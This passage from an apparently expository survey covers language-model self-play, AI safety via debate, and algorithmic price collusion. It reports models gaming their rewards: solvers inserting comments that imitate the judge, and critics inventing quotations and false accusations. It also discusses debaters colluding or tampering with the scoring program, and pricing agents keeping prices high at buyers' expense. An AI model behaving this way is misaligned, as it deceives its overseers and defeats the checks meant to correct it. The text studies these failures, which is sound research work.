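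It is also unclear how much the solver learns that is new. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, gave trained and untrained models many attempts at each problem. The trained models did better with few attempts. With many attempts, the untrained models did slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant. The training seems mainly to have made the models more reliable at finding solutions they could already find occasionally. Chae and colleagues argue that this is a limit in principle, because training can only reinforce answers that the model sometimes produces. This limit is loose, because a language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any answer. How far training can go therefore depends partly on how many attempts the designer can run.

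### R-Zero: agreement in place of a check

R-Zero, another system from 2025, does without Python. It trains two copies of a model in turn, freezing one while the other learns. The solver answers each question several times, and its most common answer counts as correct. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, set out the rewards. If a share *s* of the solver's answers match the most common one, the proposer earns

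min(*s*, 1 − *s*)

minus a penalty for wording that resembles other questions in the same batch. The solver earns 1 for each answer that matches the most common one.

If six answers out of ten agree, the proposer gets a reward of 0.4. The reward peaks at 0.5, when exactly half agree. Disagreement is only a rough sign of difficulty, because a badly worded question also splits the answers. The most common answer may also be wrong, and then the solver learns to repeat its mistake.

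At first, this works about as well as checking. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, R-Zero raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average on seven mathematics benchmarks from 42.6 to 49.1, while Absolute Zero raised it to 46.4. For an 8-billion-parameter model, R-Zero raised the average from 49.2 to 54.7, and Absolute Zero raised it to 52.7. But models trained with R-Zero typically stopped improving after about three rounds, and their performance then fell back towards that of the untrained model.

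Accuracy inside the loop is a poor guide to whether the solver is improving. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), which builds on R-Zero, gives the solver ten training steps after every five for the proposer. The solver's accuracy drops sharply each time a new set of harder questions arrives, even if the solver is improving. Researchers have nevertheless continued to extend the method. *LongZero* (2026) applies it to reasoning over long texts and lists other versions for games and agents.

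### SPIRAL: zero-sum games as practice for mathematics

A language model can also compete with itself by playing ordinary games. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had one model play both sides of noughts and crosses, a very simple form of poker, and a negotiation game. The rules decide the result, and the reward is zero-sum. This is like the self-play used to train Go programs, except that the model reasons in words before each move. Liu and colleagues wanted to know whether that reasoning would help with other tasks.

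Self-play on several games raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score across eight benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning from 34.0 to 44.5 per cent. Self-play on poker alone raised it to 43.4, while imitating 25,000 games by a stronger model raised it only to 39.7. A model that had already been trained heavily in reasoning gained just 1.4 points from self-play.

It is less certain why poker should help with algebra. Liu and colleagues used another language model to look for the same habits in the games and the mathematics solutions. Late in training, working through cases one at a time appeared in 72 per cent of games and 71 per cent of solutions, while calculating expected values appeared in 78 per cent of games but only 28 per cent of solutions. These figures are consistent with habits carrying over from poker to mathematics, though the games may also have brought out skills the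 model already had.

Training against an opponent that keeps changing seems to matter. A model trained against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, went from winning none of its games to winning 62.5 per cent. But it gained less on the benchmarks than the self-play model, which won 50 to 53 per cent of its games against recent versions of itself throughout training.

Self-play needed one correction to stay stable. The same parameters receive opposite rewards for the two sides of every game, and one side may have an advantage, such as moving first. Liu and colleagues therefore subtract the average result for the player's role in that game from each reward. If the first player averages 0.4, a win counts as 0.6 instead of 1, and a loss as −1.4 instead of −1. Without this correction, the reasoning the model wrote before each move shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its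 benchmark average fell from 44 to 40.

### Questions that lose their variety

Problem-setting loops more often fail because they lose variety. *Entropy* measures how evenly a model spreads probability over its options. It is 0.69 if the model gives two answers a probability of 1/2 each, and falls to 0.06 if the model gives one of them 0.99. In *entropy collapse*, entropy falls towards zero during training, and the model produces nearly the same output every time.

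Chae and colleagues found entropy collapse in Absolute Zero. Entropy collapsed more slowly when they stopped training the proposer role, probably because the shared parameters then received updates from one role instead of two. Changing the proposer's reward so that it peaked at a 50 per cent success rate had little effect on entropy and lowered accuracy by 2 per cent.

A solver with very low entropy can stop the contest. If it gives the same answer at every attempt, it gets each problem either always right or always wrong, and the proposer earns nothing either way. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) saw the proposer stop learning for this reason under one common training method. They avoided this by training the solver only on correct answers to problems it solved at most half the time.

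The proposer can also repeat itself in ways that the designer's measures miss. R-Zero's penalty for similar wording fell during training, yet Li and colleagues found that two kinds of repetition increased. The proposer returned to questions from earlier rounds, much like the GAN that kept moving around its ring of clusters. The penalty didn't count these repeats because it covered only the current batch. The proposer also reworded problems while keeping the same solution steps, such as by turning a puzzle about chickens and rabbits into one about cars and wheels.

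Li and colleagues responded by comparing each question with a memory of all earlier ones. They also had a code-writing model turn each question into a short program, and compared the programs instead of the wording. With these changes, and some old questions mixed into the solver's training, the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving for five rounds and reached 52.6 on mathematics.

In *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) found that the proposer in their own R-Zero runs stagnated early, between the first and second rounds, and that the usual measures of repeated wording did not show it. After five rounds, their 8-billion-parameter solver averaged 39.4 per cent on six benchmarks, compared with 38.9 per cent for the untrained model.

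Dineen and colleagues argue that proposers settle on fixed phrases because language, unlike a game, has no rules to prevent it. The rules of Go force a player who wants to create a difficult position to find strong moves, whereas a proposer can use any template that makes the solver disagree with itself, without understanding why the question is hard. Dineen and colleagues therefore imposed an artificial rule that bans the proposer from using a random 15 or 25 per cent of its vocabulary in each batch, apart from a few protected symbols. The banned words keep changing, so the proposer can't rely on the same phrases.

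Forbidding 25 per cent raised the solver's average from 39.4 to 43.8 at 8 billion parameters, but lowered it from 38.3 to 36.5 at 4 billion. The milder rule raised the average at 4 billion by one point. Each figure is the average of only three runs, with errors of several points on some benchmarks, so this one-point gain could easily be chance.

### What happens without a filter

Most of these repairs change the rewards or the way the proposer writes. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Survive or Collapse* that the choice of which questions enter training matters more. They tested this on two tasks, using a 4-billion-parameter model as both proposer and solver. In one task, the solver predicts what a Python program will print. The other uses an artificial language with 15 operators and two integer variables, in which every valid program has exactly one answer.

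On the Python task, a filter admits a program only if it runs and gives the same output twice. For the artificial language, the filter rejects expressions that fail, such as those that divide by zero. Pu and colleagues switched the filter on or off and varied the rewards separately.

The solver's reward depended on either the true output or agreement among its own 16 answers. Under the agreement rule, an answer earned *k*/16 if *k* of the 16 matched it. The proposer earned 1 minus the solver's success rate, measured against either the true output or the output the proposer had claimed.

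| Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Filter | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True output | True output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| True output | Own agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Own claim | Own agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| True output | True output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Own claim | True output | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| True output | Own agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
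| Own claim | Own agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

Before training, the model scored about 0.14 on the Python task and 0.53 on the other task. All four reward combinations improved on both tasks when the filter was on, including the one in which neither reward used the true output. All four fell to almost zero on the Python task without the filter.

When the solver is rewarded for agreeing with itself, a wrong answer gets the same reward as a right one if all 16 attempts give it. Agreement is easiest on ambiguous questions, so bad questions lead to more reward than good ones. Within about 200 steps, the solver's reward was close to 1 and its accuracy close to 0.

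Pu and colleagues call the collapse irreversible. The training method compares each answer's reward with the average reward of its group. When all 16 answers agree, each earns 1, so the average is also 1 and every difference is zero. The solver then receives no gradient that could reverse the collapse.

In Python, solvers rewarded for predicting the true output failed for a different reason. Without the filter, the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on random ordering or side effects, and the solver couldn't learn to predict results that depended partly on chance. The artificial language doesn't allow such programs, and the two solvers trained on it with this kind of reward finished near where they had started. So the claim that every reward fails without the filter holds for Python, but not for a language that rules out ambiguous questions.

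On the unfiltered Python task, a solver rewarded for agreeing with itself unexpectedly collapsed in fewer steps when the proposer learned from true outputs than when the proposer learned from its own claims. Pu and colleagues suggest that a proposer trained on true outputs writes clearer programs, and that the solver reaches agreement fastest on those. The solver's reward doesn't require the agreed answer to be right. The effect is on the speed of collapse and may not be general. In the artificial language, the solver did better with the proposer that learned from true outputs, ending at 0.38 against 0.18. With the filter on, that pairing did no harm on either task.

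Pu and colleagues also let some of the rejected programs through, using the combination in which neither reward depended on the truth. When 5 per cent leaked through, the gap between the solver's reward and its accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but its accuracy on the test questions fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 at a leak of 20 per cent, but 0.004 at 40 per cent. Even at 40 per cent, a broader average over several kinds of test stayed slightly above its starting level, so a designer who watched only that average would have missed the collapse.

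Filtering doesn't keep the contest productive indefinitely. After about 160 steps, the proposer contributed few new problems and the solver mostly learned from old ones. After about 440 steps, the solver stopped improving. Late in the run with no leak, less than 1 per cent of the proposer's output entered the training pool. Loosening the filter did not help, because the proposer was producing too few new problems at the right level of difficulty.

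### A third role to judge the questions

Bailey and colleagues tried to keep useful problems coming for much longer. Their 7-billion-parameter model writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. They collected 3,323 theorems and gave three copies of the model different roles. For each theorem not yet proved, the proposer writes a simpler, related one. The solver attempts both theorems eight times each. The third copy, called the Guide, scores the new theorem for relevance and clarity, and does not learn during the run.

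The proposer's reward is the product of the Guide's score and a difficulty score. The difficulty score is 1 minus the solver's success rate, but it is zero if the solver always failed or the theorem was among the easiest 30 per cent of the batch. The proposer therefore earns little for a hard theorem if the Guide rates it as irrelevant or needlessly complicated.

After about 200 rounds, the small model had proved more of the theorems than a model with 671 billion parameters proved in four attempts at each. This comparison favours the small model, which by then had made some 1,600 attempts at each theorem and trained on its successes. It is more informative to compare self-play with ordinary training of the same small model. A curve fitted to the results predicts that the self-play version would eventually prove 7 percentage points more of the theorems. The self-play version also proved nearly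 10 per cent of the 1,346 theorems that the ordinarily trained version never proved, though it had about twice as many attempts. This is some evidence against a tight limit on what such training can add.

Without the Guide, the proposer exploited a loophole by writing theorems with conclusions of the form "this or that or that". These came to make up more than 80 per cent of its theorems, compared with under 10 per cent of the originals, and the conclusions grew to almost ten times the normal length. The solver could prove more of these theorems, but they helped it less with the real ones. Even so, the predicted final success rate was only modestly lower without the Guide, at 65.5 per cent compared with 67.1 per cent, and the fitted curves are uncertain by about 1 percentage point.

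Linking the proposer to unproved theorems made a bigger difference. Without that link or the Guide, self-play did no better than ordinary training. A proposer that was never trained did better, but the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem that proposer could write. Training the proposer added little in Absolute Zero, perhaps because those runs were too short for the solver to master the kinds of problem an untrained proposer could write.

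People supplied two of the three ingredients, the target theorems and the Guide's instructions. Bailey and colleagues wrote the instructions after a long trial run in which they repeatedly checked the proposer's theorems for faults and told the Guide to mark those faults down. They think harder problems would need a Guide that learns too. *J-Zero* (2026) also adds a judge to the proposer and solver. When the judge is a model, the contestants may learn to produce whatever it scores highly, which is a central problem in debate.

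### Collusion or shared error

Some of these failures look like collusion, since both roles can earn high rewards while nothing useful happens. In the experiments by Pu and colleagues, a solver that gave the same wrong answer 16 times to a program with a clear output would earn the full reward for agreement. A proposer whose reward depends on the true output would also earn the maximum, because the solver always fails. R-Zero has a milder version of this problem, since both sides gain from more agreement when fewer than half of the solver's answers agree.

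In the strict sense, though, rivals collude when they hold back or help each other because of how the other will respond. A proposer that hid the answer in the wording of its questions, for instance, would be colluding with the solver. None of these studies shows collusion of this kind. Each role followed its own reward, and the proposers found templates and the solvers found answers that scored well. Sharing parameters makes it harder to tell collusion from each role following its own reward, because every update to one role also changes the other.

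The simpler explanation for much of what went wrong is that copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a majority vote among them has the same weakness as self-play in Go.

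## Debate: two copies of a model argue before a judge

In debate, two copies of a model argue against each other and a judge decides which won. The judge, a person or another model, knows less than the debaters or reasons less well. Researchers want to use debate on questions that no program can check, such as whether a summary of a long document is fair. Debate's usefulness therefore depends on whether a weak judge can pick the right winner.

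### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training models on this game:

1. Both debaters see a question, and each gives an answer. The two answers may be the same.
2. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. The judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information.
4. The reward is zero-sum, so training pushes each debater to win as often as possible.

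After training, the designer can take a debater's opening answer and skip the argument.

Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. A debater who changes their answer halfway through, say to Hawaii, loses. The debaters follow a single line of argument to a point that the judge can settle, so the judge never sees a full list of the merits of each place.

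The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, honesty is the best way to win, and self-play might find that strategy as it found good moves in Go. Irving and colleagues said that only experiments could show whether the claim holds in a particular setting.

The theoretical support for debate comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. A computer can quickly solve problems in the class P. For problems in NP, it can quickly check a "yes" answer given the evidence, such as a completed sudoku. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes, and experts believe it is far larger than NP. A quick judge can solve problems in P alone and can settle problems in NP by checking evidence from a single model. Irving and colleagues showed that the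 same judge can settle any question in PSPACE by listening to two debaters, provided the debaters are perfect.

For example, suppose a debater claims there are 169 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. The debater must then say how many are below 500 and how many are above, and at least one of those figures has to be wrong. The opponent picks a half with a wrong count, and the debater splits it again. After about ten splits, they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. A range a billion times larger needs only about thirty more splits.

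*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes games in which the debater arguing for the correct answer can expect to do better, even with limited computing time.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. A judge network that saw six random pixels named the digit correctly 59.4 per cent of the time. They then had an honest debater and a liar take turns choosing which six pixels to reveal. The honest debater beat every possible lie on 88.9 per cent of the pictures. But the debaters could not lie about a pixel, and they chose their moves by search, without training. The liar also had to name its false digit in advance. When it did not have to, the figure fell to 74.4 per cent.

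### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The prime-counting debate works because the opponent can tell which half is wrong. Suppose instead that a debater falsely claims that a 600-digit number is prime. The debater divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and says of each range that it contains no factor. Standard tests can quickly show that a number isn't prime without finding any of its factors, so the opponent knows that at least one of the 1,000 statements is false. But it may have no practical way to find out which. If the rules require it to name one, it will probably pick a true statement and lose.

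An *obfuscated argument* is a false argument broken into so many parts that neither debater, not even the one making it, can find the flaw. Lying this way is easier than refuting the lie, whereas debate assumes the opposite.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) responds by giving the opponent an easier job. One debater, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a claim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. The prover gains only from differences between the estimates and the truth. In the example, the estimator could say that each range has a 99.9 per cent chance of containing no factor, and the prover could beat that only by knowing something about where the factors are. The proof shows that a good estimator can keep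 the prover's expected gain in each round small.

The guarantee also requires the honest side to have a stable argument, one whose conclusion stays the same if the estimates are slightly wrong. The argument about 1,000 ranges is unstable, because raising every estimate from 99.9 to 100 per cent changes the conclusion from "probably not prime" to "prime". It isn't clear how many important questions have stable arguments.

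### Training debaters against a weaker judge

In 2024, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained language models to debate by self-play. The questions were about long passages and had two possible answers, and each debater had to defend the wrong one half the time. Training the debaters made the judge more accurate. But the judge chose between answers the researchers supplied, so the experiment didn't show whether debate could teach a model to find better answers itself.

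Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this on competition-style mathematics. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is training in which a model's verdicts supply the reward. It is prone to *reward hacking*, where the learner gets a higher reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task better. They used a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class as both solver and critic, with different instructions for each role:

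1. The solver writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The critic reads it and writes a short critique.
3. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right.
4. If a share *r* of the votes goes to the solver, the solver earns *r* and the critic earns 1 − *r*. Both roles update the same parameters, while the judge never changes.

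They compared this with training a solver alone, either on the same judge's verdicts or on the true answers. In the first two rows below, they used the true answers only to measure progress.

| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Solver alone, weaker judge | 72.6% |
| Solver and critic, weaker judge | 74.7% |
| Solver alone, true answers | 77.3% |

Debate raised peak accuracy by about 2 percentage points, or 45 per cent of the gap between the weak judge and the true answers. It helped more later in training by keeping accuracy near its peak, although accuracy stopped rising after about 40 per cent of the training. Without a critic, the solver's accuracy fell after its peak while its reward kept rising, because it had learned to insert comments imitating the judge. About 90 per cent of its solutions contained such comments by 30 per cent of the way through training. The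 judge's reviews shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

The critic exploited the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues therefore penalised critiques above a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. The critic then won some debates by pointing out steps the solver really had skipped, but it also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

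The tactics got worse when the judge was weakened by turning off its reasoning and limiting its reply to 50 words. The critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply made the verdicts more reliable and brought accuracy almost up to the level of debate with the normal judge, even though the solver's replies were full of capital letters and accusations.

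Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with less encouraging results, according to Kenton and colleagues. The solver's accuracy also rose in the Wells experiment, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and exploitation of the judge worsened during training. The model could already solve most of the problems before training, and Wells and colleagues had limited the length of its reasoning to make the task harder. The two experiments also used different models and training methods, so it is hard to say why Kenton's went better.

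Kenton and colleagues have some evidence that the rivalry itself mattered. Preliminary runs with a critic that did not learn produced no better results than a lone solver. In Absolute Zero, by contrast, training the proposer added little to what the solver gained from practice.

### How human and model judges did in 2026

Other experiments have tested judges on debates between models not trained to debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for a set of experiments on unfamiliar scientific and technical topics. In the main experiment, participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. When a single model argued for one of the statements and answered questions, accuracy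 did not change significantly (51.3 per cent before, 48.8 per cent after). The debate group had more room to improve because it started ten points lower, but it also finished higher.

Model judges gave mixed results in the same study. GPT-5.2 improved from about 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79, a drop that could be chance. A small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72 to 48 per cent. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) suggests that, without training, debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, which may explain some of these results.

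People are also open to manipulation. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about detective stories, in which one debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: padding, jargon, logical fallacies, or an early claim meant to anchor the reader's opinion. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95 per cent interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers used only tricks that had swayed at least one of six model judges, so an average trick might have less effect. But they told the models which tricks to use, and debaters trained to win might find more effective ones.

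Speaking order mattered even more. The human judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) found instead that the second speaker had the advantage when a model judged debates on questions of opinion. A fixed handicap for one side therefore wouldn't work for every judge. Irving and colleagues had suggested running each debate twice with the order reversed, which would help in both cases but double the judge's work.

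The 2025 study also offers some support for the claim about lying. Models were more persuasive when they defended positions they already held. But when another model compared the arguments directly, it rated those that went against the debater's own position as better written. A judge who rewards good writing could therefore favour a debater arguing against its own position.

### When opponents learn less than partners

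The theory of debate mostly assumes that the debaters already know how the judge will respond. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, study debaters who have to learn this. In each round of their model, a yes-or-no question arrives and a proposer suggests an answer. The proposer and a responder then exchange arguments, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters know which kinds of judge are possible but not which one they have. They see the verdicts but never the true answers. The aim is to propose as few wrong answers as possible over *T* rounds.

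One example shows why the responder has to actually oppose the proposer. The same question comes up in each of *T* rounds, and the proposer has two arguments to choose from. With the good argument, the judge gives the right verdict whatever the responder says, while with the bad one, the judge repeats the responder's answer. If the responder always contradicts the proposer, the proposer keeps losing until it finds both the right answer and the good argument, and it makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average. If the responder always agrees, a wrong answer may never be challenged, and the proposer makes at least *T*/4 mistakes on average.

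Cooperation does better in another example. It has one easy question, whose answer the judge reveals regardless of what the debaters say. The rest are hard questions whose answer is always "no", but the proposer has to guess which of two arguments will convince the judge. Lechner and colleagues prove that partners who share the aim of learning the truth make at most one mistake, while opposed debaters can make *T*/2 mistakes, even when each has the best possible guarantee against a bad result.

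Against a determined opponent, the proposer loses half the hard rounds even though it gives the right answer, so no strategy can guarantee fewer than *T*/2 losses on average. A proposer that also guesses at random on the easy question stays within that limit, so it still counts as optimal even though it gets the easy question wrong half the time. An opposed proposer that remembered the judge's first verdict on the easy question would do as well as the partners. The theorem shows only that playing to avoid defeat doesn't guarantee learning, which is weaker than showing that opposition prevents it.

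The results about unreliable judges are more worrying in practice. Suppose the best cooperating debaters make at most *d* mistakes on a problem when the judge is always right. If the judge errs in *k* rounds, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to *k* × *d*. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the labels, *k* wrong labels lead to about *k* mistakes plus some smaller terms.

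All of this is theory, with deliberately extreme examples and no experiments on language models. The cooperating debaters also share the goal of finding the truth from the start, and a designer who could count on that would have much less need for debate.

### Could two copies collude?

Irving and colleagues recommended giving both debaters the same parameters, because a much stronger debater could tell lies that its opponent couldn't refute. But identical copies might find it easy to cooperate. For instance, the solver could give a wrong answer and the critic could choose not to challenge it.

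The usual reply to concerns about collusion is that debaters with a zero-sum reward can't both gain from it. In Kenton's game, the two rewards add up to 1, apart from penalties for length and format, so if the critic lets wrong answers pass, the solver gains what the critic loses. Taking turns to win would give each debater an average of one half, which evenly matched opponents get anyway, and whichever one was due to lose could gain by breaking the deal. Irving and colleagues add that letting debaters remember past debates doesn't change the best way to play. In simulated markets, by contrast, all the sellers can profit by competing less.

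This reply needs some care when one model plays both roles, because the model's total reward is 1 whatever it does, so training on the total would teach it nothing. Kenton and colleagues instead train each turn on its own role's reward. Their program holds the earlier turns fixed and generates several versions of the next one. If one critique exposes an error and another hides it, the first will usually earn more, and training makes critiques like it more likely. Training would therefore constantly push against any tendency to collude.

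One test by Kenton and colleagues comes close to studying collusion, though that was not its purpose. They told the solver to give wrong answers and the critic to mislead the judge, which meant defending those answers. With the weakened judge, training still brought peak accuracy to about the same level as in debates without these instructions. The solver learned to ignore its instructions and solve the problems, apparently because that was an easier way to win, while the critic kept inventing errors. In the ordinary runs, critics often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions.

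This is encouraging but limited evidence. Kenton and colleagues call the instructions a mild test, and a habit of colluding that a model had learned in earlier training might be harder to remove. The reply also fails if the game stops being zero-sum. Irving and colleagues warned that if the designer rewarded both debaters for seeming honest, they could get the reward by telling lies that agreed with each other. A very capable debater might tamper with the program so that both sides always won. Holland, Zhu and Xue add in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) that a debater can win honestly and still choose its arguments to serve some other aim that the verdict doesn't affect.

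A more ordinary danger is probably that both copies share a blind spot, like the Go program KataGo's blind spot for rings of stones. A zero-sum reward encourages the critic to look for errors, but the critic can still miss the ones that fall in that blind spot.

### What the designer supplied

Unlike Go, debate has no outside check on answers to the questions that motivated it, so the designer has to supply a judge and tell it what to reward. Kenton and colleagues also chose the problems, limited the length of the critic's arguments, and cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable. They set the word limits after seeing the critic dominate the debates. The drawback is that a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

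The judge seems to have limited the critic's progress. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues used the true answers to train the critic, and it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. When its reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's verdicts responded too little to the critic's arguments, or were too inconsistent, for the critic to learn from them.

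The researchers also had the true answers, so they could check the verdicts against them and see that the word limits worked. A designer who used debate on questions without known answers would have to find the right limits some other way.

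## Learners that stop competing: collusion in simulated markets and hidden signals

Two sellers can both earn more by keeping their prices high, which leaves buyers paying more, whereas two debaters with a zero-sum reward cannot both gain by going easy on each other. The sellers' behavior is collusion in a broad sense, where supposed rivals, or a learner and whatever is meant to check it, both gain in a way that defeats the contest's purpose. It can happen even in a market where one experimenter writes all the rules and the sellers cannot communicate.

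### Two sellers that learn by trial and error

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates a market with two firms, each with its own learning program. In every period, both programs choose one of 15 prices at the same time. Each unit costs 1 to make. The products differ slightly, so the cheaper firm sells more but does not make every sale. Some buyers leave if both prices are high. The programs start with no knowledge of demand.

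They learn by *Q-learning*, which keeps a table of estimates. The entry Q(*s*, *a*) estimates the long-run profit from charging price *a* in situation *s*. Here, the situation is the pair of prices from the previous period, so there are 225 situations and 3,375 entries. After each period, the program updates one entry:

Q_new(*s*, *a*) = (1 − α)Q(*s*, *a*) + α[π + δ max Q(*s*′, *a*′)]

where π is the profit just earned, *s*′ is the new situation, and the maximum runs over the prices *a*′ available there. The learning rate α sets how fast old estimates fade, and δ = 0.95 sets how much the program values profit one period later. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes explores by picking one at random. Exploration is constant at first and gradually fades to nothing. A session ended when neither program had changed its preferred prices for 100,000 periods,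 which took 850,000 periods on average with middling settings.

If each firm charges its best response to the other's price, both charge about 1.47 and earn 0.22 per period. This is the competitive level. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge about 1.92 and earn 0.34 from each. Calvano and colleagues place the actual average profit π̄ on a scale between the competitive profit π_N and the monopoly profit π_M:

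Δ = (π̄ − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

Δ is 0 at the competitive level and 1 at the monopoly level. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration schedule, average Δ ranged from 0.70 to 0.90. In the main example it was 0.85, which corresponds to a profit of about 0.32 per firm. Δ fell to 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four.

### Why nobody has to send a message

Suppose both firms charge 1.92 and one cuts its price to 1.66. Under the experiment's demand formula, its profit for that period rises from 0.34 to 0.41, and the other firm's falls to 0.20. If the game ended there, the cut would be profitable. But if the cut leads to even one period in which both firms charge the competitive price, the firm that cut earns about 0.11 less in that period than it would have if both had stayed at 1.92, which outweighs the 0.07 it gained. A firm that has learned to expect this does better by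 keeping its price up, and it needs to know only last period's prices to do so.

Collusion only works here because the firms' combined profit depends on the prices they set. Together they earn 0.68 at the monopoly price and 0.45 at the competitive price, so the game is not zero-sum and both can gain by competing less.

To test whether the programs had learned to retaliate, Calvano and colleagues waited until prices settled, then forced one program to undercut the other for a single period. When both had been charging 1.78, the other program typically responded by dropping its price to about 1.54. The first program also kept its price low for a while. Both then raised their prices again, usually returning to the earlier level within five to seven periods. The cut was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases and reduced the first program's long-run profit by 3 to 4 per cent. Calvano and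 colleagues read this as punishment followed by a return to cooperation. Profits also stayed near the competitive level when the programs had no record of past prices or counted only current profit, as economic theory predicts.

### Punishment or poor exploration?

A program may also keep its price high because it never learns that a lower one would be more profitable. If it tries a low price only a few times, when conditions are bad, its estimate for that price stays low, and once exploration has faded it won't try that price again. Prices would then be high because the program failed to learn, without any threat keeping them there.

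*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) reviews several results suggesting that pricing programs can reach high prices without the threat of punishment. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that short-sighted programs price competitively if they also update their estimates for prices they did not charge. Hansen, Misra and Pai got high prices from simpler algorithms that cannot punish rivals. Epivent and Lambin forced a price rise in the same market as Calvano and colleagues and saw the same price war as after a cut, even though a price rise gives rivals nothing to punish. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) gives conditions under which Q-learning sellers reach high prices without any reward or punishment, though in most standard markets such sellers would not be playing best responses. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites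 work in which enough random exploration removed collusion, and adds that there is no evidence that Q-learning is widely used to set real prices.

Calvano and colleagues answered some of these objections. After a small forced price cut, both programs' prices fell below the cut price before recovering, which is hard to explain if the system was just drifting back to its previous state. In a later paper, they classed their result as genuine collusion because the programs retaliated against price cuts and because prices depended on how much weight the programs gave to future profits.

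Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then trained 1,024 pairs of sellers, switched learning off and examined the finished policies. They confirmed that a one-period price cut usually doesn't raise profit. But they also calculated the best possible long-run plan against each partner's fixed policy, and it raised profit by 17.5 per cent on average. A seller could therefore have gained by departing from the high price if it had then followed a better plan instead of returning immediately to its old policy.

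They also found that in nine out of ten pairs, every possible combination of prices led back to the same resting point, so these pairs would have returned to it after any disturbance, not only a price cut. When they matched the trained sellers with a scripted opponent that charged a high price until someone undercut it, and the competitive price permanently after that, 77 per cent of the sellers undercut it within four periods.

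These pairs trained for a fixed 2 million periods, whereas training in the original experiment continued until behaviour settled. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five more pairs under the original rule, and the best plan still gained 10.4 per cent. Five pairs is a small sample, but the evidence now favours the critics on the mechanism: the sellers react to price cuts, but their reactions do not make undercutting unprofitable for a rival that plans ahead. High prices appear in both experiments.

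Collusion also depends on which partner a program trained with. When Calvano and colleagues gave trained programs new partners, Δ fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, but the programs kept learning and recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso swapped partners with learning turned off, Δ, measured on prices instead of profits, fell from 0.67 to 0.13. Changing partners can therefore break up collusion, but if the sellers are still learning, the designer would have to keep changing them.

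### Language models as sellers

Q-learning takes so long that a firm could hardly train it on real customers, but language models need no such training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two copies of GPT-4 in the same market for 300 periods. Each copy saw the last 100 periods of prices along with its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for its next turn. They instructed each copy to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperating or avoiding price wars.

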